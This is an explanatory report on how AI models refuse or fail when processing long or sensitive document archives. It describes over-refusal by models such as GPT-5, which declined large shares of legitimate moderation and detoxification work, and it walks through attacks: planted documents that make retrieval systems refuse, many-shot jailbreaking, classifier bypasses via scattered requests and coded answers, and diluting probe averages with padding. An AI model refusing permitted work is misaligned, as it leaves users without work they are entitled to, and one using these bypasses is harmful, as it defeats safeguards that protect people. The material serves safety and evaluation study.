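1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Potash found three triggers among 1,024 paragraphs on Moonshot, which gives *p* = 3/1,024, or about 0.3%. The table applies that rate to a project with 1,024 documents, split into requests of different sizes.

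| Documents per request | Requests needed | Chance that a full request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 95% |
| 512 | 2 | 78% |
| 100 | 11 | 25% |
| 16 | 64 | 5% |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.3% |

At this rate, a request is more likely to fail than to pass once it contains 237 documents. Archives on sensitive subjects would reach that point much sooner. If one document in twenty triggered a refusal, 14 documents would be enough.

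The formula assumes that documents are independent, meaning that a document is equally likely to be a trigger whether or not the one before it was. This is rarely true of real files. A mailbox may have thousands of dull messages and then a week of threats. When triggers cluster, fewer requests fail than the formula predicts, but the ones that fail cover the part of the archive that the user most wants to read.

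The rate is also uncertain because it is based on three paragraphs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.86%, which would put the chance of failure for 100 documents between 6% and 58%. The test also used random encyclopedia paragraphs on one provider's service, so a user with a different archive should measure the rate on a sample before planning around it.

Bisection works well when triggers are rare. In an archive with hundreds of them, both halves would keep failing, so submitting each document separately would be simpler. Either way, a provider that monitors for abuse might count the repeated rejections against the account, so it may be wise to explain the project to the provider first.

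### A model's own judgment follows a different curve

Adding documents never makes a hard filter of this kind less likely to reject a request. But for the models in COVER, refusal rates generally fell as the number of passages rose from 1 to 20, even though every set contained at least one unsafe passage. Rates rose when more of the passages were unsafe. These results don't fit a rule that one unsafe passage is enough to trigger a refusal, and they suggest that the models respond to the mixture as a whole.

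Sullutrone and colleagues offer two explanations. Safe passages may obscure the unsafe ones, or a prompt with many documents may look more like the ordinary tasks used to train models to be helpful than the short questions common in safety training. Refusals become more common as unsafe passages are added, which mainly supports the first explanation.

The way the team cut the texts may also have contributed. They limited the passages in each prompt to a total of 3,328 tokens to fit the smallest context window among the models. A single passage could use the full 3,328, but in a set of twenty, each could have at most 166 tokens, or about 125 words. An unsafe passage in a large set was therefore much shorter than one on its own, and the test doesn't measure what happens when the whole input gets longer.

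A model can refuse a smaller share of the prompts that contain unsafe text and still refuse more prompts in total. The number of hadith prompts with at least one unsafe passage grew from 60 when each prompt held one passage to 1,556 when each held twenty. The refusal rate among these prompts would have to fall by a factor of about 26 to keep the number of refusals the same. For a model that judges the mixture, the overall risk of refusal is the chance that the input contains unsafe text multiplied by the chance that the model refuses when it does. As the input gets longer, the first chance rises and the second may fall, so the overall risk can rise or fall.

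In another test, much of the added text was itself harmful. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built 2,970 cases, each with a question and three, five or seven passages in a fixed arrangement. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. The Llama model rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, but putting one harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled the rate. Increasing the number of passages from three to seven in the same arrangement raised refusals by about 20–25%. The model refused most often in chemistry, followed by medicine and law, and cybersecurity was among the least affected subjects.

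The two studies suggest that the amount and share of harmful text matter more than the number of documents. The mixture may also affect a content filter that gives the whole input one score. In tests by Chu and colleagues, ordinary news text helped hate speech get past Llama Guard this way. The formula instead fits filters that reject an input on any single match.

Even irrelevant text can change what a model refuses. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) on a benchmark of harmful tasks, with padding added to the input. Refusals shifted unpredictably and, for some models, rose significantly after a certain amount of padding. A model that handled ten pages of an archive may therefore treat the same pages differently inside a thousand-page file.

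### Non-answers caused by length alone

A model may also fail to answer because the file is long, even if nothing in it is sensitive. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this with invented facts about fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures. Some questions contained a false statement that the model should have corrected. As the file grew, models increasingly declined to answer instead:

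| Model | Non-answers with 2,000 tokens | Non-answers with the longest file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 90% (128,000 tokens) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 79% (512,000 tokens) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 25% (512,000 tokens) |

Haiku declined 70% of these questions at 64,000 tokens, well short of its 200,000-token context window. All the models answered ordinary questions about facts in the file almost perfectly up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Haiku got 38% right when the file was in plain text and 82% to 87% in three other formats. Plain text was the best format for Sonnet at 512,000 tokens, so no single format is always the safe choice.

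A user working with sensitive files could easily mistake non-answers caused by length for safety refusals and waste time rewording the request. A reply such as "insufficient information" suggests that length is the cause but doesn't prove it. A better check is to ask similar questions about a harmless file of the same length and format. If the model declines those too, length is the more likely cause.

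### What chunking saves and what it loses

Splitting a document into smaller requests limits how much text one trigger can block. If a user had sent the 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs to Moonshot in 64 requests of 16, the three triggers would have caused at most three requests to fail, and at least 976 paragraphs would have gone through. Each failed request would also have narrowed the search for a trigger to 16 paragraphs. Smaller requests also help avoid the lengths at which the model stops answering.

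When a model reads the material in separate pieces, the user loses the links between documents. In the trafficking case, one message might read "same place as last week" and another, sent six days earlier, might give an address. A model that sees each message without the other could mark both as irrelevant. The historian has a similar problem with a phrase whose meaning shifts over several years of a newspaper.

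Chunking can also remove the context that shows that a passage is a quotation. A court judgment may introduce a threat, quote it for two pages and then explain why it was a crime. If a chunk starts after the introduction and ends before the explanation, the model receives only the threat. Chunking may therefore cause more refusals, though less is lost each time.

Overlapping the pieces helps with sentences near the edges. Sullutrone and colleagues used a 25% overlap, which on a long text adds about a third to what the model has to read. But an offending sentence in the overlap can block two pieces, and a threat there may be counted twice.

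Splitting a document between letters, articles or message threads is usually better than splitting it after a fixed number of words. A short note at the top of each piece can give the source, date and speaker. The failed experiment with "historical and religious" gives little reason to expect that such a note will reduce refusals, but the note can help the model understand who is quoting whom. The software should also record every piece it sends and the response, so that an empty answer doesn't go unnoticed when the results are combined.

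Having a model compare summaries of the pieces can recover some of the lost links, but only if the summaries kept the relevant details. If the first pass dropped "same place as last week" as small talk, the second pass can't connect it to the address. Where such connections matter, as in the lawyer's case, it makes sense to rerun the most important threads without splitting them.

### Documents planted to cause a refusal

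A document can cause a refusal by accident, but someone can also write one for that purpose. The known attacks target retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the user's question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single planted "blocker" document can make such a system refuse to answer a particular question. The attack succeeds if the user gets no answer, so the attacker doesn't need to make the model give a false one.

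Shafran and colleagues developed a method that produced easily detected documents, and they left open whether an attacker could make ones that looked normal. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced TabooRAG, a method whose documents contain no commands to the model. These documents make an ordinary question look risky, and the model refuses because of its safety training.

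The team tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Documents prepared with one model also caused refusals in others, because developers train their models to refuse similar things. Even after a filter removed documents with suspicious instructions, TabooRAG succeeded more often than any earlier method. Its success rate was 67.3% higher, in relative terms, than the average of the best earlier results.

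Models have become much better at resisting cruder attacks. On one set of questions, an older method that relied on explicit commands blocked 74.8% of answers from Llama 3 8B but only 5.6% from GPT-5.2. The newer attack uses documents that contain no commands, so ignoring commands doesn't help against it, and a model that ignored risky context would be easier to misuse. This makes the attack hard to remove by training alone.

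The attacker does face practical limits. TabooRAG needs a separate document for each question, so the attacker has to anticipate what the user will ask. The document also has to get into the collection and rank high enough in the search. Those conditions are hard to meet in a closed archive of old newspapers, but easier when the files come from an adversary. The other side in a lawsuit knows which facts are in dispute and can guess the lawyer's questions. Criminals on a forum may know that analysts copy their posts, and they can post as much as they like.

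The damage a planted document does depends on how the software handles a refusal. If a moderation system treats "no answer" as "no violation found", a user can protect a threatening post by making the model refuse to judge it. If a legal review tool treats a refusal as "not relevant", the document is left out of the case. Both systems should mark the item as unresolved and send it to a person. Trying a second model is worthwhile, but the same planted document can make both models refuse, so two refusals don't show that the question was improper.

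Bisection can find a planted document the same way it found the Wikipedia paragraphs. A document that causes a refusal wasn't necessarily planted, since the article on Simon Cheng had the same effect without anyone intending it. An analyst who suspects tampering should keep the document and record its source, because it may show that the group expects machines to read its posts.

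## Defenses against long-context attacks and their side effects

Attackers can plant a document that makes a model refuse legitimate requests, and they can also use a long input to help get harmful requests answered. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern when the real request comes. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that the attack worked more often as the number of examples grew. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that length alone can also weaken safeguards, even if the added text is harmless.

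Some legitimate files look like these attacks. A content moderator might teach a model the platform's rules by pasting in 300 correctly labeled hateful posts, followed by a new post to classify. A lawyer might upload months of chat logs in which two people answer each other's questions about drugs and weapons. Researchers have mostly tested the defenses on attacks, short requests and ordinary coding work, so the side effects described below for files like these are inferences from how each defense works, unless a measurement is given.

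### Limiting length

A shorter context window would prevent many-shot attacks altogether. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2024 but wanted users to keep the benefits of long inputs.

A length limit applies to every file, regardless of content. At 30 words each, the moderator's 300 posts total 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens. That is three times what a typical model could accept at the start of 2023, but little more than 1% of a million-token window. A limit strict enough to keep attackers from supplying hundreds of examples would also block the moderator's posts. The lawyer could split the chat log, but would lose the links between messages in different pieces.

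### Retraining the model

Anthropic fine-tuned a model, meaning it trained the finished model further on new examples, to refuse prompts that looked like many-shot attacks. Attackers then needed to include more examples in the prompt, but with enough of them the model still gave harmful answers.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got better results with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations, number puzzles, and attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. The original model was highly vulnerable to attacks that nearly filled its 8,192-token window, but those attacks almost never worked on the retrained model. They project, however, that attacks on one dataset would start to work again at about four times that length, and today's largest windows are more than a hundred times as long as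 the one tested.

The measured side effects were mostly mild. The retrained model refused fewer harmless requests than before on OR-Bench, which includes many requests that only sound harmful. It was also just as good at learning a rule from examples in the prompt, an ability the moderator's prompt depends on. But OR-Bench uses single requests, and the examples in the learning test were strings of ones and zeros, so neither test resembles a prompt full of hate speech.

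The retrained model did less well in long, harmless conversations. Two other models compared the replies and rated the original model's better in 52% to 59% of cases and the retrained model's better in 18% to 23%. None of the replies was truly inappropriate. The retrained model gave fewer explanations and lists, so the difference may be stylistic.

A model could learn to tell the moderator's prompt from an attack, because the sample answers in an attack are themselves harmful, while the moderator's are labels such as "hate" or "allowed". A developer would probably have to include prompts like the moderator's in the training data as harmless examples. Otherwise the model might learn to refuse whenever it sees a long run of hateful text, much as Fu and colleagues' retrained Llama 1 came to refuse most ordinary news.

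### Cleaning or rewriting the input

Chat models use special markers to separate the user's messages from their own. A provider's software can strip these markers from anything a user submits, which makes an invented dialogue look less like a real one. In tests by Ackerman and Panickssery, stripping the markers was enough to stop the attacks on three of four datasets, and combining it with retraining worked best. They suspect that retraining would matter more on larger models.

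Stripping markers would not affect most chat logs, which label each message with the speaker's name and the time. But if the lawyer has a raw export of a suspect's chats with a chatbot, it may contain the same markers, and removing them would run the two speakers' messages together. In a criminal case, it can be crucial whether the suspect or the chatbot first mentioned a weapon.

Anthropic had more success with methods that classify a prompt and modify it before the model receives it. In one case, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic was still studying how these methods affected the model's usefulness.

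How a defense affects document work depends on what the software changes. A warning placed before the file leaves the source intact. But if the software rewrites or deletes passages, a historian who asks for a translation will get a faithful translation of the altered text, and may see no sign that it was altered.

### Classifying requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples to catch attacks. The examples were generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, which is separate from the document that sets out Claude's values. One classifier checks the input. The other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token.

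Checking the model's output works against many-shot attacks because an attack succeeds only if the model produces harmful text, however long the prompt is. This check should also interfere less with content moderation, since a moderator who submits 300 hateful posts and a new one to classify gets back only a label. It helps translators less because a faithful translation reproduces any harmful material in the source.

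These classifiers also detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so hateful posts should not trigger them. They are more likely to affect legitimate users working with material such as a seized manual on poisons.

When tested on kinds of attack held back from training, a Claude model refused 14% of attacks without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In the paper's other main result, people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an earlier prototype without finding a method that worked on most questions, but that prototype refused far more legitimate requests.

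Attackers later got past both classifiers. Some scattered parts of a request through a long, harmless-looking input. Others had the model write its answer in coded language that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier built in response, which judges the model's output together with the input that led to it. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in it as in the older pair.

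The exchange classifier also refused a smaller share of real traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073% for the older pair. Seeing the question and answer together might explain part of the difference, since an answer about a toxic chemical may look suspicious alone but harmless next to a question about a court judgment. Context could also count against a legitimate user who asks about a weapons manual, because even a routine answer about its page numbers comes with a dangerous input. Cunningham and colleagues didn't report separate results for questions about harmful documents, so the net effect on these users is unknown.

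### How a probe reaches a verdict

Using a second language model to check everything is expensive, and it could double the cost of a request if the checker is as capable as the main model. An activation probe costs far less because it uses numbers that the main model has already computed. It works in four steps:

1. As the main model processes each token, it produces a list of numbers called activations, which represent the token in its context.
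2. The probe turns each list into a score. In the simplest version, it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high score suggests misuse and a low one suggests harmless text.
3. The probe combines the scores of all the tokens into one.
4. If the combined score is above a threshold, the system treats the request as possible misuse.

The third step matters most for long files. Suppose a file has 100,000 tokens. A passage of 200 tokens scores +5 per token and all the others score −1. The average is

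(200 × 5 − 99,800 × 1) / 100,000 = −0.988

The file easily passes a threshold of 0. The same passage would push the average above 0 only in a file shorter than 1,200 tokens, so an attacker could hide the passage by adding harmless text.

The probe could instead average the scores within a small window, slide the window along the file and keep the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, the highest average is +5, however long the file is. A window also protects against stray errors. If a single token scores +5 by mistake and its neighbors score −1, the window's average is only −0.4, but a probe that takes the single highest score would flag the file.

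The 200 tokens might be an attacker's request for working malicious code or a sample of such code quoted in an analyst's archive. If the tokens score +5 in both cases, the window detects both. Taking the maximum solves the problem of length, but distinguishing an archive from an attack depends entirely on the token scores.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compared ways of combining the scores. The results of this Google DeepMind study informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers made long test prompts by combining harmful or harmless requests with entire codebases. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

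| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over the whole prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest single-token scores (five versions) | 0.0% to 1.73% | 1.85% to 82.14% |

The team also trained the probes in different ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule. Plain averaging still failed about as badly as the arithmetic predicts. Probes that used the highest single-token score ranged from excellent to useless, and the best of them had a slightly lower overall error than the window. The team chose the window for further experiments because its results were less uncertain.

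A probe that uses a weighted average can also work if its training includes long prompts. That version missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much.

The 1.23% false positive rate was measured on ordinary software code, which rarely contains passages about breaking into computers. A threat-intelligence archive of the same length might contain hundreds of them, so its false positive rate would probably be higher, though the study gives no figure for such files.

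### Misuse or merely dangerous words

Developers want these probes to detect misuse, so they include harmless text about dangerous subjects in the training data. Kramár and colleagues used questions about past break-ins, requests to check code for weaknesses, and exercises from computer security courses. The window probe correctly passed about 93% of single requests of this kind, so it does more than match words. But it missed 8.58% of short attacks, 26.25% of attacks spread over several messages, and 42.46% of attacks disguised as stories by another model.

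A newer probe can locate misuse within a session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built it for Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI, and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They split sessions into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk harmful or harmless. If a user asks for help with an attack and the model refuses, the request is labeled harmful and the refusal harmless. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so each score also depends on the earlier text.

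At its main setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of entirely harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a full language model reading the text itself, caught 72.7% of the chunks. The probe also caught most of a collection of attacks that had worked on Beam, reducing the share that would succeed undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%. These attackers had not tried to evade the probe, so attackers who did might succeed more often.

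The probe flagged 0.80% of harmless chunks in sessions that were harmless throughout, but 21.0% of harmless chunks in sessions that also contained harmful ones. Harmful material in one part of a session might make the probe more likely to flag other parts. If so, an analyst's routine question could trigger a flag because of the malware report above it.

But the labels may account for part of the difference. When Alfano and colleagues examined the flagged chunks in harmful sessions, many seemed to contain harmful material that the labeling model had missed. The true rate is therefore probably below 21.0%, though they didn't estimate it. The model in their sessions was also working with tools, and half the sessions were shorter than about 19,000 tokens, so a scholar using a model to read a large archive might get different results.

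Both probes detect only cyberattacks, so neither should flag the historian's propaganda or the moderator's hateful posts. Content filters are more likely to block that material.

### A second check for doubtful cases

A provider can combine two detectors in a cascade. The first checks everything using little computing power and passes suspicious cases to the second, which uses more. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computing power but doesn't stop the user.

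In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, a classifier based on a smaller Claude model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. When Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The second check therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged.

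The cascade used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a single exchange classifier on all traffic. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Here, the same system had both the low refusal rate and the resistance to attack.

Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% probably mostly because the classifiers were retrained and their thresholds reset, rather than because of the new design. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older pair of classifiers already refused only 0.073%. These rates also include correct refusals of real attacks, so the new design's false positives are at most 0.05% of all traffic.

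A second check helps a legitimate user only if the second detector is better at recognizing legitimate work, and it may not be. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own flagged 14.09% of harmless single requests about computer security, about twice the window probe's 6.71%. Combining the two gave a lower overall error than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. But the overall error gives little weight to mistakes on harmless security requests, so the combination could score well and still often flag analysts' legitimate work.

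The moderator's and the lawyer's files are likely to reach the second stage more often than ordinary ones if their subject falls within the detector's scope. An exchange classifier could then detect that the user wants a label or a date. A detector that checks only the input would have to base its decision on the file and the instruction.

### What a low average hides

An average of 0.05% means one refusal in 2,000 requests, but specialists don't send average requests. The rate for any group depends on how many of the refusals fall on it:

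group's rate = overall rate × (group's share of refusals ÷ group's share of traffic)

If one group sent 1% of the traffic and received all the refusals, its refusal rate would be 0.05% ÷ 1% = 5%, or 38% with the older figure of 0.38%. These are extreme cases, since some refusals surely fall on other people, but a provider can report a tiny average refusal rate while refusing a small group's requests far more often.

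Anthropic hasn't published the real distribution for these classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues do mention that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but they give no figure. The two studies of cyber probes offer better evidence because each tested ordinary and security-related work at the same threshold:

| Probe | Harmless ordinary work flagged | Harmless security work flagged |
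|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | 0.7% of short coding prompts | 6.71% of single requests, 11.48% of longer conversations |
| Alfano and colleagues | 0.56% of coding sessions | 5.73% of single requests |

In both studies, single security requests were about ten times as likely as ordinary requests to cause a false alarm. If security work made up 1% of the traffic screened by Kramár and colleagues' probe, the overall false-alarm rate would be 0.76%, barely above the rate for ordinary coding. But an analyst who sent 20 such requests a day would still average more than one false alarm a day.

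Alfano and colleagues compared whole coding sessions with single security requests, so the comparison is rough. The 11.48% figure for longer conversations is also uncertain. Every percentage published for that test is consistent with a set of 61 conversations, in which case 11.48% would represent only seven false alarms.

The false positive rate also varied with the source of the sessions. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 2.48% of harmless sessions from their own synthetic data, 6.93% of those from deployment and 19.30% of those supplied by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of almost nine percentage points, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. The difference between synthetic and deployment data is clearer, and it is a reason to doubt false positive rates that a developer measured only on synthetic data.

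Raising the threshold reduces false alarms for everyone but lets more misuse through. At a higher threshold, the same probe flagged only 2.00% of harmless security requests and 0.09% of coding sessions, but it caught 65.0% of harmful chunks instead of 93.1%. False alarms became less common but no more evenly spread, as security requests were now 22 times as likely as coding sessions to cause one.

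Developers partly choose which users get more false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues calculated the overall error, they weighted false alarms on ordinary work 25 times as heavily as those on harmless security work. They also set their thresholds using data with no harmless security requests. They explain that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts, but that occasionally flagging a harmless security request is acceptable. That makes sense for a product with millions of users, most of whom never ask about security. But the detector that ranks best in the comparison may not be the best one for the analyst's work.

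### What happens after a flag

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds to it. There are four common responses:

| Response | What the user gets | Main problem in a long job |
|---|---|---|
| Block | An error, an empty answer or one that breaks off | One passage can cost the user the whole request |
| Pause | A notice, with a choice of what to do next | An unattended job waits until someone acts |
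| Label | The full answer, with the flag recorded | Repeated flags may count against the account |
| Weaker model | An answer from a less capable model | Quality and wording may change partway through |

A label disrupts legitimate users the least, but it doesn't stop anyone from getting an answer. It suits material where one answer can do little harm and a person can review the labels later. A provider is unlikely to rely on it for material about weapons, because the user would have the answer before anyone reviewed the label.

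When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it had the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry that a classifier flagged. Opus 4.8 also answered requests suspected of distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this affected under 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic would tell users each time.

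An average close to 5% could mean that everyone gets the weaker model about once in twenty sessions, or that one user in twenty gets it every time. Biologists were probably closer to the second case, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as it later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Many of these flags were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers flag even though Anthropic knows they are probably harmless. The margin ensures that a request that only slightly deceives the classifier is still flagged. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June, it added a classifier to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The new classifier stopped that method in more than 99% of cases, but it also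 flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

The margin can shrink again as the classifiers improve. In August, Anthropic took expert advice and rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Everyday health questions benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so the change may have helped a historian of chemical warfare less than a nurse.

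Work on the cyber classifiers seems to be less advanced. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier stops before the answer begins, but only in the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists these as biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models. Cybersecurity isn't among them, which implies a higher false positive rate, though Anthropic gives no numbers.

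Rerouting a request to a weaker model makes sense if the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. The weaker model can still summarize an incident report, but it offers less help to someone planning a new attack. The same reasoning doesn't work for propaganda. A good translation of a hateful pamphlet is equally hateful whichever model produces it, so sending the pamphlet to a weaker model would lower the quality of the translation without making anyone safer.

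The weaker model's answer may be enough for many analysts and is usually more useful than an error, but it can be unclear which model answered. Even professional testers couldn't readily tell, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about attempts to evaluate Fable 5. The weaker model also has its own safeguards and may block the request too.

Long files make rerouting more likely to recur. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the checks cover everything the model reads, including attached files, search results and text from connected services, so a single passage in an attachment can trigger the switch. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or choose another model.

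If the user switches back while the flagged request is still in the conversation, the same safeguards may reroute it again. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before retrying. An analyst who has finished with a malware report could also start a new conversation for questions that don't depend on it. For questions about the report itself, the analyst may have to remove the passage that caused the flag or accept the weaker model's answer.

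## Trust and safety: refusals that distort the data

When a model refuses an analyst's question, the analyst loses one answer and usually knows it. A moderation team that runs thousands of posts through a model also calculates statistics from the results. If the posts the model refuses differ from the rest, statistics based on the remaining posts will be wrong.

Trust and safety departments, which deal with abuse on online platforms, use models for several kinds of work:

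- **Labeling.** The model compares each post with a written policy and returns a label such as "threat" or "allowed". These policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's.
- **Finding patterns across accounts.** The model groups similar posts, which can reveal that dozens of accounts are harassing the same person.
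- **Rewriting abuse.** The model turns a hateful post into a civil one with the same meaning, a task called detoxification. Pairs of original and rewritten posts can then train other software to do the same.

### How a small refusal rate changes the count

Suppose a platform wants to know how much of its content is hateful. It draws 10,000 posts at random, of which 1,000 are hateful. The model refuses to label 20% of the hateful posts and 1% of the others, and labels the rest correctly.

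| | Hateful | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Labeled | 800 | 8,910 | 9,710 |

The platform would measure a prevalence of 800 ÷ 9,710, or 8.2%, when the true figure is 10%. The model refused only 2.9% of the posts, but the platform would underestimate the amount of hate by almost a fifth.

Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", which means that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself. If a server failure had deleted 290 posts at random, the measured prevalence would have stayed close to 10%. Collecting more posts would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't correct the estimate, so the platform would still get 8.2% with a million posts.

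Refusals can also distort trends. If last year's model refused nothing and this year's model refuses at the rates above, hate will seem to have fallen from 10% to 8.2% even though nothing has changed on the platform.

Refusals can harm the search for patterns even more. To connect two accounts through similar threats, the model has to process both posts. If it processes each with a probability of 80%, independently of the other, it processes both only 64% of the time, so losing a fifth of the posts means losing more than a third of the connections. In practice, a model will often treat near-identical threats alike, so it may refuse every post in a campaign and miss the campaign entirely.

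The platform's estimate of the prevalence of hateful posts depends on how it treats the 290 refused posts. The estimate is 8.2% if the platform drops them, 8.0% if it counts them all as harmless, and 10.9% if it counts them all as hateful. If the other labels are correct, the true prevalence in the sample is between 8.0% and 10.9%, so the platform can at least publish that range.

It can get a better estimate by having people read some of the refused posts. If a moderator reads 58 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 40 are hateful, the best estimate for all 290 is 200. That brings the total back to 1,000 hateful posts, with a margin of error of about 30. The moderator has to read only 58 posts, though they include some of the worst material in the sample.

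### GPT-5 and hateful images

The 20% in the example is invented, but one model slightly exceeded it in a real test. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,178 posts that combined text with an image to check for hate speech. GPT-5 refused 261 of the posts, or 22%. None of the other eight models refused more than four, and the smaller GPT-5 mini refused none.

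Human annotators had judged 462 of the posts to be hateful. GPT-5 refused 33% of these and 15% of the others. Even if it had labeled all the remaining posts correctly, its estimate of the prevalence of hate would have been 34% instead of 39%.

Dividing the posts by whether the text would be hateful without the image makes the pattern clearer. The totals below leave out six posts missing from the study's breakdown by type.

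| Text on its own | Whole post | Refused by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Not hateful | 90 of 185 (49%) |
| Hateful | Hateful | 114 of 318 (36%) |
| Harmless | Hateful | 38 of 139 (27%) |
| Harmless | Not hateful | 19 of 530 (4%) |

GPT-5 most often refused posts that used hateful wording but were not hateful as a whole, such as satire or posts that quote an insult to condemn it. Moderators especially need correct labels for these posts because simpler systems tend to mistake them for abuse. A classifier trained on GPT-5's labels would get too few examples of these posts and of real hate.

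Refusals also affected the comparison between models. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the nine models at naming the type of hate, 80.5%, but Sun and colleagues left refused posts out of that figure. Counting them as errors would lower it to about 63% and move GPT-5 from first place to eighth. A platform that chose a model by its published accuracy could easily pick one that refuses to classify a fifth of the posts.

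Sun and colleagues reduced the problem with a simulated trial, in which a second model generated arguments for and against calling a post hateful and GPT-5 gave the verdict. GPT-5's refusals fell from 261 to 77, and its accuracy, counting refusals as errors, rose to about 81%. The researchers think it helped that GPT-5 was weighing evidence rather than handling raw abuse. The method needs several model calls for many posts, which would be expensive on a large platform.

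These rates come from GPT-5, which is no longer current, and from posts that the team selected and partly generated to be difficult. GPT-5 refused only one of the 361 posts in which the text, the image and the combination were all harmless. Most posts on a real platform are of that kind, so its overall refusal rate there would be much lower. But the gap in refusal rates between hateful and harmless posts, which distorts the count, could be just as wide.

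### Some targets disappear more than others

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) found that nine models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of requests to detoxify posts, depending on the model and the collection of posts. These requests should be easy cases, since the user is asking the model to remove the abuse. The three English collections contained about 47,000 posts in total.

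The researchers also counted an answer as a refusal if it added moral advice to the rewritten post. This makes the rates higher than a count of plain refusals would be, but it suits the purpose, because a post with a lecture attached is useless as training data.

Almost all the models refused the more toxic posts more often. Swear words mattered less. In the collection with the highest refusal rates, only about a fifth of the refused posts contained any, so a team can't search for profanity to predict which posts the models will refuse.

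Refusal rates also varied by the target of the hate. Im and colleagues divided each target's share of the refusals by its share of the original posts. A ratio above 1 means the models refused posts about that target more often than average.

| Target | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

Suppose a model refuses 20% of all posts, and posts about nationality make up 10% of the collection. If the model refuses nationality posts at 1.63 times the overall rate, it refuses about 33% of them, and their share of the finished data falls from 10% to 8.4%. Software trained on that data would have fewer examples of abuse against foreigners to learn from, and might handle such abuse worse.

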